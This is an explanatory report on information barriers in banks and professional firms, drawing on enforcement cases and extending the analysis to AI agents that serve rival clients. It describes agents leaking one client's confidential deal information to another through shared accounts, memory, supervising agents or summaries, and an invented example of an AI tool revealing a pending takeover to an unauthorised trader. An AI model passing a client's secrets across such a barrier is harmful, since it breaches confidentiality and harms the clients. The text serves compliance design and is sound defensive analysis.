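A bank needs information barriers because traders who deal in a company's shares could profit from what the company has told the bank's lenders or advisers in confidence. A company that wants a loan or advice on a takeover has to tell its bank things that the stock market does not know, and loan contracts often require it to keep reporting material changes in its business. The law restricts trading on such material non-public information, meaning unpublished information that would matter to an investor's decision.

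Legislators can separate commercial from investment banking, or let one bank do both and restrict the flow of information between them. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023), in *Know Your Customer*, trace how the US and Europe have moved between these options. The US required separation from 1933 to 1999. After the 2008 crisis, it banned banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit (proprietary trading). An expert group proposed a similar ban for the EU in 2012, but the member states could not agree on one, and the EU relies on information barriers inside banks instead.

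### The legal duty and the protection it brings

Section 15(g) of the US Securities Exchange Act requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written policies and procedures reasonably designed, given the nature of its business, to prevent the misuse of material non-public information (official text, GovInfo). Congress added this duty in 1988 (amendment notes, Counsel Stack). Investment advisers, including the investment arm of the consultancy McKinsey, have an almost identical duty (*Prevention of misuse of nonpublic information*, Counsel Stack).

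The duty concerns the procedures themselves, so a firm can breach it even if nobody trades on a leak. A firm can also breach it by failing to enforce a good written policy. Section 15(g) lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, require specific procedures, but does not itself prescribe separate departments or lists.

The UK rule gives firms a permission and a reward for using it. Under the FCA's *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, part of the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority, a firm with a Chinese wall between two parts of its business may withhold information held in one part from the other part and from the other part's clients. The firm must take reasonable steps to keep the wall effective and must monitor it adequately. In return, it gets three kinds of protection:

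- a defence against proceedings for certain offences of misleading the market
- a defence against FCA enforcement and damages claims based on a duty to disclose or use the information
- under FCA rules on business conduct and client assets that depend on what a firm knew, freedom from being treated as knowing what the wall kept from the people who acted.

The second protection eases the dilemma of an adviser who knows Bank A's ceiling price and wrongs Bank B by withholding it. It applies only if at least one of the two parts of the firm does regulated financial business or ancillary work, so an advisory firm outside that field could not rely on it.

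Haselmann and colleagues explain that a similar protection in EU law lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its lending department has inside information, provided that effective internal arrangements keep the information from the traders. Without a barrier, one loan officer's knowledge could stop the whole bank from trading that company's shares.

It is unclear how the UK protection would apply to agents, because it depends on what "individuals" know. If a trading agent had read the lending files but no human trader had, a firm might argue that no individual acted with the knowledge. This argument looks weak, because the protection also depends on an arrangement that withholds the information from the other part of the business or prevents its use there, and an agent that reads both parts' files defeats that arrangement.

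### How a bank runs its barrier

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2024) against Morgan Stanley describes the bank's procedures between 2018 and 2021. The bank divided its staff into a private side, whose employees routinely received material non-public information, and a public side, whose employees traded in the markets for the bank and its customers. A control group (many firms call it a control room) in the compliance department tracked who had received what information.

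A securities firm with information barriers might advise Bank A on its plan to buy a regional lender and also trade the lender's shares.

1. The advisers on the private side log their receipt of the plan with the control group.
2. The firm puts the regional lender on its watch list, which is confidential. The traders keep trading, but compliance staff monitor trades in the lender's shares by the firm, its employees and people connected to them.
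3. The advisers want a trader's opinion on how the market would react. Before they tell her about the plan, the firm formally brings her across the wall and records it.
4. She may no longer trade the lender's shares or related securities for the firm or its clients, encourage others to trade them, or pass the information on.
5. Once the plan is public, or is so out of date that it no longer matters to investors, the reason for these restrictions has gone and the control group can release her.

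Firms also use restricted lists, which limit or forbid trading and recommendations across the whole firm. A restricted list prevents more than a watch list, but it also reveals more, because every trader can guess that a deal is under way if the regional lender suddenly appears on it. A client can likewise learn something from an agent's refusal.

Morgan Stanley also had rules for bringing outsiders across the wall. Before staff gave an investor material non-public information to test interest in a sale of shares, they had to ask whether the investor wanted to be wall-crossed and warn that the information was confidential. They could disclose only what they reasonably needed to, and if they were unsure whether a fact was material, they had to treat it as material or consult the legal and compliance department.

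### What depends on history

Banks combine a fixed division between departments with temporary restrictions that depend on what the firm or an employee has learned.

| Control | What triggers it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Private or public side | The employee's job | What she may receive |
| Watch list | Information the firm has received | Nothing directly, but compliance staff monitor trades |
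| Restricted list | Usually a deal the firm is working on | Trading and recommendations by the whole firm |
| Wall crossing | Information this employee has received | Her trading, recommendations and disclosures |
| Release | The information becoming public or out of date | Nothing, since it ends the restriction |

Wall crossing uses an employee's history to limit what she may do with what she has learned. This makes it closer to the Brewer-Nash write rule than to the read rule, which uses a subject's history to decide what it may read next. Wall crossing is much less restrictive than the write rule, though, because the employee can still trade every unrelated share. The bank can allow this because it trusts her not to repeat the secret, but it does not yet have the same reason to trust an agent.

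The division between departments also separates functions rather than clients, so the advisers to Bank A and the advisers to Bank B would both sit on the private side. Morgan Stanley's policy limited confidential information to employees who had a legitimate business reason to know it and no duties that could create a conflict, but staff had to apply that test themselves each time they shared something. If a firm divided its agents only into public and private sides, as banks divide their staff, one private-side agent could read the acquisition plans of both Bank A and Bank B, so the firm would need the read rule as well.

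Releasing staff from an information barrier does not end their duty of confidentiality to the client. Once Bank A announces its offer publicly, securities law may no longer restrict a trader who knew of it. But the highest price Bank A would have paid is still secret, and Bank B could use it to predict how Bank A will bid next time. The firm should therefore not approve an agent's history of the deal for use with other clients just because its compliance department has released the staff who worked on the deal.

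### Virtu and the shared login

Virtu Americas, a US broker-dealer, executed orders for large institutional customers and also traded for itself. In a 2023 complaint, the SEC alleged that Virtu had failed to separate the two businesses. From January 2018 to early April 2019, according to the SEC (2023), practically anyone at the firm and its affiliates, including Virtu's own traders, could open a database that identified customers and showed their completed trades. They could use either of two generic logins that staff widely knew and often shared. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) notes that the alleged access did not depend on a business need for the data.

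In the SEC's example of the danger, a trader could see that a large customer had been trading a share all day, guess that the customer would continue the next day, and trade ahead of it. The charge under section 15(g) did not require proof that anyone had done this. The SEC also accused Virtu of falsely telling customers that only employees who needed the data could see it.

Virtu has said that it voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019, and that the wider access coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database (Tiger Brokers, *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*). The case ended in December 2025, when Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent injunction against violating section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. Under the settlement, the SEC dropped every other claim, including all those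 against the parent company (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025), so no court decided whether Virtu had misled its customers.

Agents can recreate the shared login through a service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person. Developers may give all of a firm's agents the same service account because that is easy to set up. Suppose the account opens Bank A's plan at 9:00 and Bank B's plan at 9:05. The database cannot show whether two separate agents did this, each working for one bank, or whether one agent now has both plans.

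A rule that depends on access history cannot work properly when the record shows only an account that several agents share. If the system keeps one history for the account, the first agent to read Bank A's files locks every other agent out of Bank B's. If the system ignores the history to avoid this, a single agent can read both banks' files. The firm should instead give each session its own short-lived login, tied to the session's label, and have the database check that label on every request.

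The same check has to cover copies of the data, including the agents' search index. The SEC's complaint against Virtu concerned a backup database as well as the one in daily use.

### Morgan Stanley and the crossings that nobody recorded

The Morgan Stanley case involved block trades, in which a shareholder sells a large holding privately to a bank, usually at a discount, and the bank resells it to investors. Sellers want secrecy because traders who hear about the sale will sell their shares first and lower the price. The Morgan Stanley desk mainly responsible for block trades earned about $1.4 billion in revenue between January 2018 and August 2021, according to the US Department of Justice.

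The SEC found that the head of that desk, Pawan Passi, and a subordinate had leaked upcoming sales to selected investors. On 19 March 2019, a shareholder emailed Passi at 1:35 pm to invite bids for at least 36 million shares in Invitation Homes, a US property company, and thanked him for keeping the discussion confidential. Passi phoned a hedge fund manager within the same minute. Starting at 2:10 pm, the fund took a short position, which gains if the price falls, equivalent to 950,000 shares. Morgan Stanley bought 43 million shares that afternoon, sold 2.5 million of them to the fund and made about $3.4 million on the trade.

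These leaks also benefited the bank. An investor that had already sold short would need to buy shares to close its position, so Morgan Stanley could count on at least one large buyer and bid more aggressively. Passi received training on the confidentiality policy every year, but as with an agent instructed to be discreet, this did not prevent the disclosures.

The barrier inside the bank also failed. The private side consulted traders on the public side to price blocks. It formally brought them across the wall for sales that were to be registered with the SEC, but typically not for unregistered sales, so they then faced none of the restrictions that follow a crossing. The bank's rules also did not require it to put shares in unregistered sales on the watch list, although it often did.

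The public side sold some of these shares short while the private side was negotiating to buy them. The SEC (2024) found that the bank had not monitored these trades well enough and could not sufficiently examine whether the confidential talks had prompted them. It did not find that the traders had used confidential information.

Even when the monitoring system raised an alert, the review could fail. In February 2021, public-side traders built a short position during two days of negotiations over the sale of a block. Almost a year later, a reviewer dismissed the alert, reasoning that the sale had taken place overnight and so nobody could have traded on inside information during market hours. But the negotiations had been under way during those hours.

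Morgan Stanley agreed to pay more than $249 million, made up of about $138 million in profits from 28 transactions, $28 million in interest and an $83 million penalty. Passi paid $250,000 and accepted limits on working in the industry. Unlike Virtu, Morgan Stanley acknowledged responsibility for conduct related to the findings, in a separate agreement with prosecutors.

A wall-crossing rule depends on someone recording the crossing. If the private side doesn't record it, every later control treats the trader as uninformed. A computer system can avoid this problem for AI agents by logging each file an agent reads and each message it receives, without relying on the sender to report it. Whoever decides whether to record a crossing should not profit from the trade.

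Agents could also make some crossings shorter. The firm could start a fresh copy of a pricing agent, give it the details of one block, get a price back and then erase the copy. The original agent would learn nothing and could keep working with the public side. The price would still be confidential, so a trader who received it would have crossed the wall.

### Evidence on whether barriers hold

Regulators discover only some leaks, so enforcement cases do not show how often barriers fail. Haselmann and colleagues instead looked for the effects of leaks in trading data. They combined two sets of German records from 2012 to 2017, one showing which banks lent to which companies and the other showing every trade by banks with a German licence. The data covered about 168 million trades, worth €3.5 trillion, made around the time of 39,994 corporate events such as earnings announcements, profit warnings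 and takeovers. They counted a bank as a company's relationship lender if it was the company's largest lender or provided at least 25% of its loans.

Banks traded their borrowers' shares in the right direction more often than luck or general skill would explain. Random guesses before and after an event would both be right in 25% of cases, and banks overall were right both times in 25.7%. For unscheduled events that moved the share price by more than 2%, a bank's chance of being right both times was 6.2 percentage points higher if it was the company's lender. Lending banks bought about 20 more shares per million outstanding before unscheduled good news and sold about 7 more per million before unscheduled bad news.

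The extra profit was about €400,000 per quarter for each lending relationship. The average relationship bank had 11 such borrowers at a time, so the total would be roughly €18 million a year. Comparing a bank's trading in the same company's shares with and without a lending relationship doubled the estimate.

Nobody observed the information crossing the barrier, so the main rival explanation is that banks lend to companies they already understand well. Haselmann and colleagues tested this in two ways:

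- They looked at trading before the lending relationship began and after it ended. The advantage appeared only while the relationship lasted, although expertise should have outlived the loan.
- They examined events that involved a borrower and another company with no ties to the bank, such as a joint venture. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the other company's shares in the right direction around such events, but it had no advantage in the same shares around other events.

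These results make a leak a much more plausible explanation than expertise. It is less certain whether the leaks were deliberate. The advantage disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%, the ones most likely to attract investigators. Lending banks also built their profitable positions through many small trades. Both patterns suggest that some traders knew their trades were improper and tried to avoid detection.

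But information could also have passed through risk management without anyone meaning to leak it. Banking rules require a bank to assess its risks centrally, so its risk managers see both the loans and the trades. If they learn that a borrower is about to announce bad news and then lower the limit on how many of its shares the bank may own, the traders can infer the news from the new limit. Lending banks were more likely to close positions that would have lost money on the coming news, though a direct tip could also explain that.

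A firm would create the same route if one supervising agent read every client's files and assigned work to the other agents. The supervisor could reveal Bank A's interest in the regional lender by telling Bank B's agent to stop studying it, even without quoting Bank A's plan. The write rule would therefore forbid such instructions. A supervisor that only starts and stops agents on a fixed schedule would avoid the problem.

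By contrast, an earlier US study, *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012), found little evidence that investment banks' clients traded profitably on the banks' inside information. The study used brokers' trading records to examine connections through takeover advice, share issues and lending. The data covered 1997 to 2002, according to the paper's catalogue entry.

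The two findings can both be true. Several differences could explain them:

- **Who traded.** The US study concentrated on the banks' clients and market making (buying and selling to serve customers). The German study covered trading on the banks' own books, where the bank keeps the profit. It counted market making too, because the two are hard to tell apart.
- **Which events mattered.** Haselmann and colleagues describe the US study as covering takeovers and earnings announcements. Their own strongest results came from unscheduled events, such as profit warnings.
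- **How close the lender was.** German companies traditionally have strong ties with a main bank, which may learn more than an adviser hired for one deal.
- **How strictly the law was enforced.** The US has regulated insider trading for longer than the EU and has historically pursued it more aggressively.

Other US studies did find signs of informed trading by lenders and loan investors, so the country studied does not by itself explain the conflicting results. Griffin and colleagues questioned some of that work because it relied on quarterly reports of share ownership, which are much less detailed than trading records. That criticism does not apply to the German data, which cover individual trades.

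The German study also shows the value of combining records. One authority had the loan data and another had the trades, and nobody had linked the two for supervision. A firm that keeps its agents' reading logs in one system and their outputs in another could miss leaks for the same reason.

### What the financial industry has written about AI tools

US regulators have so far mostly told firms that existing rules apply to AI. Lawyers at Reed Smith described guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, this way in a September 2026 podcast. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) added in *AI compliance* that regulators tend to be deliberately vague about new technology to avoid holding it back. If existing rules apply, section 15(g) does too, so a broker whose agents can read customers' orders needs written procedures that account for those agents.

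The podcast was about record-keeping, where practice is lagging. Anthony Diana said that financial firms were probably accepting more risk than usual because their legal and compliance staff did not want to obstruct AI. He added that firms often decided only afterwards which AI outputs to keep. Some firms store exchanges with internal AI tools for longer in case a regulator asks for them. Longer storage would also help with information barriers, since a firm that has deleted an agent's prompts and sources cannot later tell which side of the barrier the agent's answer came from.

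*GenAI on Wall Street* (Shen, 2025) deals with information barriers directly, using invented examples. In one, a sales trader on the public side asks an internal AI tool to summarise the bank's recent activity in a company's shares. The tool reports the trading volumes and adds that the bank's takeover team expects to sign a deal for the company the following Wednesday. The engineers had connected the tool to files that the trader was not allowed to see, so it revealed the deal without anyone attacking it or asking for the secret.

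Shen's basic rule is that an AI tool should have access only to data its user may see. This rule would prevent the leak to the sales trader but would not be enough for an agent that writes to clients, because the user's permissions limit what the agent can read but not who receives its work.

Shen also recommends separate versions of a tool for divisions that already have a barrier between them. This is a stronger control because a mistake in one user's permissions would not give that user access to the other division's files. But like the bank's own departments, the private-side version could still mix information from two competing clients.

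Shen also recommends that developers identify a tool's intended users before connecting any data, record them in an inventory, and get fresh approval before adding many more users. The bank should have a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents, with barrier breaches as a main category. The approval step addresses changes like the one Virtu blamed for its wider access, which was moving an acquired business into an existing database. Connecting an agent to a new folder can also widen access, so the firm should review new data sources as carefully as new users.

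## Client separation in consulting, accounting and law firms

Consultancies, accountants and law firms often have to separate people who do the same work for rival clients, sometimes in a single department, whereas banks mainly separate departments that do different work, such as lending and trading. Professional firms are therefore a closer match for an advisory firm whose agents serve both Bank A and Bank B. Their barriers have traditionally depended on staff to declare what they know and not pass it on, and courts and regulators have not always accepted this as enough.

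### How consultancies serve competitors

A consultancy that works for two competitors can give each a separate team. It can also impose a waiting period before a consultant works for a former client's rivals, and it can ask the clients to consent.

McKinsey's *Our Code of Conduct* includes "staffing conflicts" among the conflicts the firm has to manage. These arise when a consultant has served or is serving a client's competitor and could use confidential information. The definition depends on the consultant's history, as the Brewer-Nash read rule does, but the code does not ban such staffing outright. It leaves the details to an internal policy and states no waiting period. A client that wants a waiting period would have to negotiate it, and the code tells staff to follow any confidentiality terms in the client's contract.

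McKinsey's staff may share confidential information, including the fact that McKinsey is working for a particular client, only with colleagues who need it to serve "a client" or do their jobs. People will normally understand "a client" to mean the one who supplied the information. An agent might take it to mean any client, because Bank A's valuation would be very useful for serving Bank B. A need-to-know rule for agents should therefore name the client whose work justifies the access.

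Waiting periods also work less well for agents. They protect a client partly because its information goes out of date and partly because consultants forget. After a year, a consultant may remember that Bank A wanted to buy a regional lender but not the highest price it would have paid. An agent that saved the price in its notes can still retrieve it exactly. But if everything the agent learned has been erased, the firm does not need to wait.

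#### McKinsey's investment affiliate

McKinsey relied on trust and tradition for decades. In 2010, its managing director, Dominic Barton, began replacing them with stricter written rules, including a ban on staff and their households trading in clients' shares, according to Business Insider's *McKinsey Is Realizing That An Honor System Isn't Enough To Prevent Scandals*.

A ban on personal trading does not cover investments that the firm's partners make together. MIO Partners, a McKinsey subsidiary, invests money for current and former McKinsey partners and employees. It had put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that McKinsey was advising. Some of the partners who oversaw its investment choices also worked as consultants, and through that work they routinely learned about unpublished financial results, planned bankruptcies and mergers. The SEC announced in *McKinsey Affiliate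 to Pay $18 Million for Compliance Failures* (2021) that MIO's procedures had not dealt adequately with these dual roles. MIO paid the penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's case was about the risk of misuse, and its announcement does not identify a trade based on a client's secrets. In its one detailed example, the risk was instead that information about an investment would influence consulting work. A McKinsey partner had confidential information about MIO's investment in a company, and a McKinsey unit might have shaped the company's bankruptcy plan to favour that investment.

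A wall between consulting and investing could not have worked while the same people did both, because it depended on each partner keeping the two jobs apart in his or her own mind. An advisory firm could prevent this overlap by treating its own investments as another client in the conflict graph, linked to every company whose shares the firm holds. An agent that had read the firm's investment records could then not read those companies' files.

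### PwC Australia and the promises nobody recorded

In 2013, the Australian Treasury invited tax specialists to advise it in confidence on new rules against tax avoidance by multinational companies. That December, four partners at the accounting firm PwC Australia signed personal undertakings not to disclose what they learned. PwC Australia also sold tax advice to multinationals, but nobody at the firm appears to have recognised the conflict of interest.

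On 5 August 2015, one of the four, Peter Collins, emailed two internal distribution lists to confirm that a new law would start on 1 January 2016, a date he had learned in confidence. The same day, another partner, Paul McNab, wrote to at least one multinational that a January start "remains likely". In January 2016, McNab told the head of the tax practice that their sales effort had been "heavily helped by the accuracy of the intelligence" from Collins. The head replied with congratulations. PwC Australia's *Review of Tax Confidentiality Breaches and Related Questions* (2023) found no evidence that Collins's email led any recipient to ask whether he had broken a confidence.

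The leaks were a breach of confidence whether or not they caused financial harm, which is disputed. In the Parliament of Australia's *PwC*, a Senate committee concluded that they put $180 million of tax a year at risk and brought the firm at least $2.5 million in fees. PwC Australia says it found no evidence that its tax structures were based on confidential information, and that they appear to come from a draft law that was already public. It adds that two multinationals adopted the structure the tax office objected to most, and that both later replaced it.

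PwC Australia took more than seven years to connect the emails with the undertakings:

1. In December 2013, the partners signed the undertakings. The firm kept no central register of such promises, so its lawyers and risk staff did not know about them.
2. In 2017, risk staff found an email in which Collins described a different government consultation and added that it was "all supposed to be secret". He answered, apparently correctly, that he had signed nothing for that consultation, and they looked no further.
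3. In 2019, the tax office raised concerns about confidentiality. Risk staff wrongly believed that their colleagues had reviewed his emails thoroughly in 2017, so they treated the matter as closed.
4. In March 2021, after the Tax Practitioners Board had opened an investigation, the firm's lawyers searched the emails and learned that Collins had signed.

Each check relied on somebody's word or on an assumption about an earlier check. If a system had recorded the undertakings in 2013 and attached them to the Treasury's papers, the 2017 reviewers would have found the answer in minutes.

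The emails also lost their confidentiality labels as they were forwarded. PwC Australia says that the vast majority of staff who received the confidential information had no reason to know it was confidential. An agent can likewise drop a warning when it summarizes a text, so the system has to attach the label rather than leave that to whoever forwards the text.

Labels should include the terms on which the firm received the information, because a client's name alone would not have been enough at PwC Australia. For some consultations the government required signed undertakings, for one it asked only that few people see the draft, and for others it set no conditions. The firm could not always work out afterwards whether a disclosure had broken a promise. Some partners had forwarded papers only to get colleagues' comments for the Treasury, but this still went beyond what they had agreed to.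 An agent could do the same by sending a document to another agent for a second opinion.

The Board ended Collins's registration as a tax agent and ordered PwC Australia to maintain a register of confidentiality agreements and train relevant staff every six months. The firm also had to report on its compliance throughout 2023 and 2024, according to the Department of Finance's *Examination of the ethical soundness of PricewaterhouseCoopers Australia* (2025). A register records what staff have promised, but it doesn't stop them from emailing confidential information to a distribution list. The commercial consequences were larger. PwC Australia sold its government consulting business in November 2023, and in April 2024 it agreed to stop bidding for federal work, a pause that lasted until July 2025.

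### Can a barrier built for one case be trusted?

KPMG's barrier in the Prince Jefri case was much more elaborate than anything PwC Australia had in 2013. The House of Lords judgment describes how KPMG tried to keep the prince's information from the people who would trace the Brunei Investment Agency's money:

- It chose staff who confirmed that they had no confidential information about the prince.
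- They worked mostly in Brunei, and in London they used a restricted room in a different building from the department that had helped him.
- KPMG gave the new project separate file servers and deleted the electronic records of the old one from its systems. Its solicitors held the paper files.
- The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project, and those interviewed swore that they held none of the prince's secrets.

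The weak point was the number of people involved. About 168 KPMG staff had worked for the prince between 1996 and 1998. The solicitors reached 146 people who had worked on his projects, and all of them said they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. Another 23 had left KPMG and could not be found. About 50 people worked on the new project, and 11 of them had done some earlier work for the prince. KPMG maintained that none of the 11 knew anything confidential.

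Lord Millett adapted a test from a Canadian case, under which a firm must prove that it has taken "all reasonable" measures against disclosure. He replaced "all reasonable" with "effective", so trying hard was not enough. He also said that members of both teams might have joined from other projects and returned to them, which made accidental disclosure hard to prevent. According to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999), he contrasted KPMG's barrier, built for the occasion within one department, with the permanent arrangements between departments in financial firms. He said a Chinese wall should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm".

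Lawyers expected the Lords' criteria for information barriers to cause serious trouble for accountants. Quick (1999), in *Big Five*, reported that the criteria included strict procedures, monitoring by compliance officers and physical separation, even of dining areas. One lawyer thought it would be very difficult to build such a barrier inside a single department.

A High Court judge soon interpreted the passage more narrowly. About 660 investors in a Lloyd's insurance syndicate were suing its auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, with help from forensic accountants at Robson Rhodes. In March 1999, the investors learned that the two firms planned to merge. The merger would make the investors' own experts, who knew the strengths and weaknesses of their case, partners of the auditors they were suing.

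In the England and Wales High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), Mr Justice Laddie thought the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", and that if they did, it did not matter when they were built. He therefore rejected the investors' argument that a barrier created after the problem arose could never satisfy Lord Millett's test. He took Lord Millett to mean only that a barrier that is an established part of an institution is more likely to work than one set up for a single problem.

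Laddie found the accountants' own promises insufficient, even though only a handful of people held the secrets. He allowed the merger on condition that, until the case ended, three named accountants did not work in the same premises as anyone involved on the other side, or have any professional contact with them. They could still meet at social events. He also refused to make the investors describe how a leak might occur, because nobody can predict which mistakes people will make.

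Neither judgment concerned software that reads files by itself, so it is uncertain how a court would treat a barrier between agents. Based on the reasoning in those judgments, a court would probably give little weight to an instruction written into an agent's prompt for one engagement, and more to a limit that the document system applies to every engagement. A complete record of what each agent read would also be better evidence than sworn statements about what people remember. But if the firm deleted a session's log, it would have a gap in its evidence, as KPMG did with the 23 former employees it could not find.

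### When a law firm's screen cures a conflict

US law firms call a barrier around one lawyer a screen. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules that states adapt. By default, *Rule 1.10* (2023) bars all lawyers in a firm from knowingly representing a client if conflict rules would stop any one of them from doing so.

A screen can stop the spread when a lawyer brings a conflict from a previous firm. Suppose a lawyer who advised Bank A on its bid joins the firm that represents Bank B. The new firm may continue without Bank A's consent if it does the following:

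- It screens her from the matter in time and gives her no part of the fee. A matter is a law firm's unit of work for a client, with its own number, files and staff.
- It promptly sends Bank A a written notice that describes the screen, mentions that a tribunal may be able to review it, and promises to answer questions and objections.
- She and a partner certify that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if Bank A asks in writing, and again when the screen ends.

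The exception does not cover conflicts between lawyers who are already colleagues. An ethics opinion listed in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* states that a screen is available only when a lawyer joins a firm.

| Situation | Can the firm act without the affected client's consent? |
|---|---|
| A new lawyer's work at her previous firm creates the conflict | Yes, with a screen, notice and certificates |
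| Lawyers already at the firm represent clients whose interests conflict | No, and a screen does not help |
| A lawyer has left, and the firm wants to oppose a client she represented there who is no longer with the firm | Yes, unless the matter is the same or substantially related and a remaining lawyer has material confidential information |
| The conflict comes from one lawyer's personal interest | Yes, if it poses no significant risk to the other lawyers' work for the client |

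If the firm cannot act on its own authority, the affected client may waive the conflict under the conditions of Rule 1.7, which governs conflicts between current clients.

Lawyers have disagreed about how far to trust screens. The ABA's vote on amending the rule was close, 226 to 191, according to the D.C. Bar. New York was stricter for a long time, then changed its rule to let a screen cure some conflicts that a new lawyer brings to a firm, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Can Ethical Screens Resolve Conflicts of Interest?*

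The ABA's rule concerns lawyers and does not mention their software, but a screen that did not cover a lawyer's agents would be easy to defeat. If the new lawyer's agent saved a note about Bank A's bid in a memory that Bank B's team also uses, the team would have the information even though she had obeyed every instruction. The partner who certifies the screen would therefore need to know what the agents read as well as what the people did.

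A similar problem arises when a lawyer leaves a firm. The rule's test is whether any remaining lawyer has the former client's information, which makes sense if most of that information leaves with the lawyer who did the work. But her agent's notes may stay at the firm, where any colleague's agent could find them. A firm that wants to rely on her departure should first remove those notes or restrict access to them.

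### How conflict checks become access lists

Large law firms already connect their conflict records to their document stores, as Pereyra describes. A typical sequence is as follows:

1. Before opening a matter, staff search the conflict system for the client, its opponents and related companies.
2. If they find a conflict that a wall can manage, they create a policy that names the matter and the people it affects.
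3. The wall software sends the policy to the document store, which changes who may open the matter's files.
4. It sends the same policy to other systems that hold information about the matter, such as billing, email groups and AI tools.

Intapp sells software for the second and third steps and for connected AI tools. iManage, whose document store many law firms use, sells a similar product called Security Policy Manager. iManage's *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* describes sending policies for a matter, client or team to finance systems, Microsoft Teams, AI tools and the company's own document store.

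These connections save staff from entering each wall several times, but they also spread any error in the original policy to every system. People still have to find and enter the conflicts in the first two steps.

The choice between an inclusionary and an exclusionary wall matters more when agents have their own accounts. An inclusionary wall admits only the people on its list, while an exclusionary wall admits everyone except the people on its list. Inclusionary walls are safer for agents because a new agent account is on neither list, so an inclusionary wall blocks it and an exclusionary wall lets it in.

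Intapp offers "self-maintaining" walls that add people to an access list or remove them according to time or document activity. The time setting could serve as a waiting period. The activity setting uses a person's history, but Intapp does not specify whether reading one client's files can block a lawyer from opening a competitor's files, as the read rule would. The activity setting might instead widen access by adding lawyers who work on a matter's documents to the list of people allowed to see them.

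### Harvey's case for walls at three points

Writing for the legal AI company Harvey in March 2026, Pereyra argued that law firms' walls were designed to control a person who opens a document, and that agents need walls at three points. He did not specify how the control at each point would work, but the advisory firm's example shows why one control would not be enough.

- At retrieval, the wall decides which documents the agent may open. Without it, an agent that works for Bank B could simply read Bank A's plan.
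- In the context, the wall decides what may enter the text the model is working from. Without it, a note saved during Bank A's work could reach Bank B's session although the agent opened no forbidden file.
- At output, the wall decides where the agent's work may go. Without it, a valuation that an agent properly prepared for Bank A could end up in a folder that Bank B's team reads.

Pereyra also wants the system to refuse access when it cannot determine whether a document belongs to the matter. He says document stores often grant access instead and log it for later review. This can be tolerable when the user is a person, who may notice at once that she has opened the wrong file, but an agent goes on to use whatever it retrieves.

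Suppose an agent needs 50 documents for Bank B's matter and three of them have no matter number. It should read the other 47 and list the three it skipped. One of the three might be a contract that changes the advice, and a lawyer who did not know it had been skipped could rely on an incomplete answer.

Under his proposal, each agent would work on one matter and could not access anything outside it. This is stricter than separating clients, since an agent working on one of Bank A's lawsuits could not open the files for the bank's other lawsuits. The limit would stop agents from reusing a client's own information across matters, even when that would be useful, though a firm could relax it if the client agreed.

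#### What the July release does

Legal IT Insider's *Harvey partners with Intapp for ethical walls enforcement* reported in February 2026 that the two companies would connect their products. The connection became generally available on 23 July. Firms still create and change their walls in Intapp, and Harvey copies them.

In its announcement of the release, Harvey (2026) says that lawyers see only what they have permission to see, that the product blocks access it cannot confirm, and that firms no longer have to rely on individual discipline. Harvey's release notes, *Ethical Walls* (2026), specify that the product applies the walls when users share content, and that "walls are not implicated if nothing is shared".

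| Point of control | What Pereyra called for in March | What the release notes from Harvey describe in July |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | An agent can open only documents within its matter | A person who becomes restricted from a matter loses access to its content, typically within minutes |
| Context | Information from one side of a wall does not carry over to the other | No separate control |
| Output | The wall also applies to what the agent produces | The wall restricts sharing inside Harvey, but not by email or outside chat |

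Before the July release, a lawyer could upload a walled document to a shared workspace in an AI tool and invite a colleague whom the wall excluded from the matter. The document store would have denied that colleague access, but the AI tool had no record of the wall. iManage describes the same weakness in AI "vaults", shared collections of uploaded documents.

The release helps less in the case Pereyra described. A lawyer who moves from Bank A's team to Bank B's may still have Bank A's valuation on her laptop. If she uploads it to a private thread and asks for advice on Bank B's bid, she hasn't shared it with anyone, so according to the release notes no wall applies. The firm still has to rely on her not to use the valuation in her work for Bank B.

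Sharing also requires some discipline, because Harvey can apply a wall only to content that has a matter number. Folders copied from iManage receive the number automatically, but Harvey does not promise the same in its release notes for files that users upload by hand. Harvey calls the release a first step, and a firm should judge it by its current features.

### What agents inherit from people

When an agent opens documents for someone, the simplest rule is to give it that person's permissions. According to iManage, most agents work this way today, but the rule fails when an agent acts without being asked. An agent that starts automatically when a document receives a certain tag has no obvious person whose permissions it should use. If the firm gives it a general account instead, the information barriers that apply to individual lawyers no longer restrict it.

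iManage gives the example of an agent that prepares documents for signature. It picks up the wrong file and sends the package to a lawyer, who approves it after a quick look, and the document goes to the other side. A person was involved at the crucial step and did not help. The company also plans to let firms keep AI tools away from chosen clients, matters, departments or offices altogether, for instance in child protection cases.

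Microsoft's information barriers are based on a person's place in the organisation. *Control 1.22*, an independent guide for financial firms last updated in April 2026, explains how they work with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. An administrator divides staff into segments using company directory entries such as department. Policies then determine which segments may communicate or share files. When an employee asks Copilot a question, it can retrieve only what she could open herself.

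The guide identifies several gaps:

- An employee whom the administrator has not placed in any segment bypasses the barriers.
- A policy change can take several hours to apply.
- An agent posted in a shared Teams channel does not consistently follow the barriers of the person who asks. An agent on a public website has no information about them at all.
- Search indexes that bring in data from outside systems are not divided by segment unless the firm does this itself.

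A larger gap for client work is that segments describe only a person's current job. Suppose Jane is in the segment for Bank A's team, and the firm moves her to Bank B's. Once the directory changes, Copilot correctly stops showing her Bank A's files and starts showing her Bank B's. But the segment doesn't record that she has already read Bank A's plan, and Brewer and Nash's read rule would have refused her Bank B's files for that reason.

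### Whose history each product uses

| Product | What determines access | Whose history counts |
|---|---|---|
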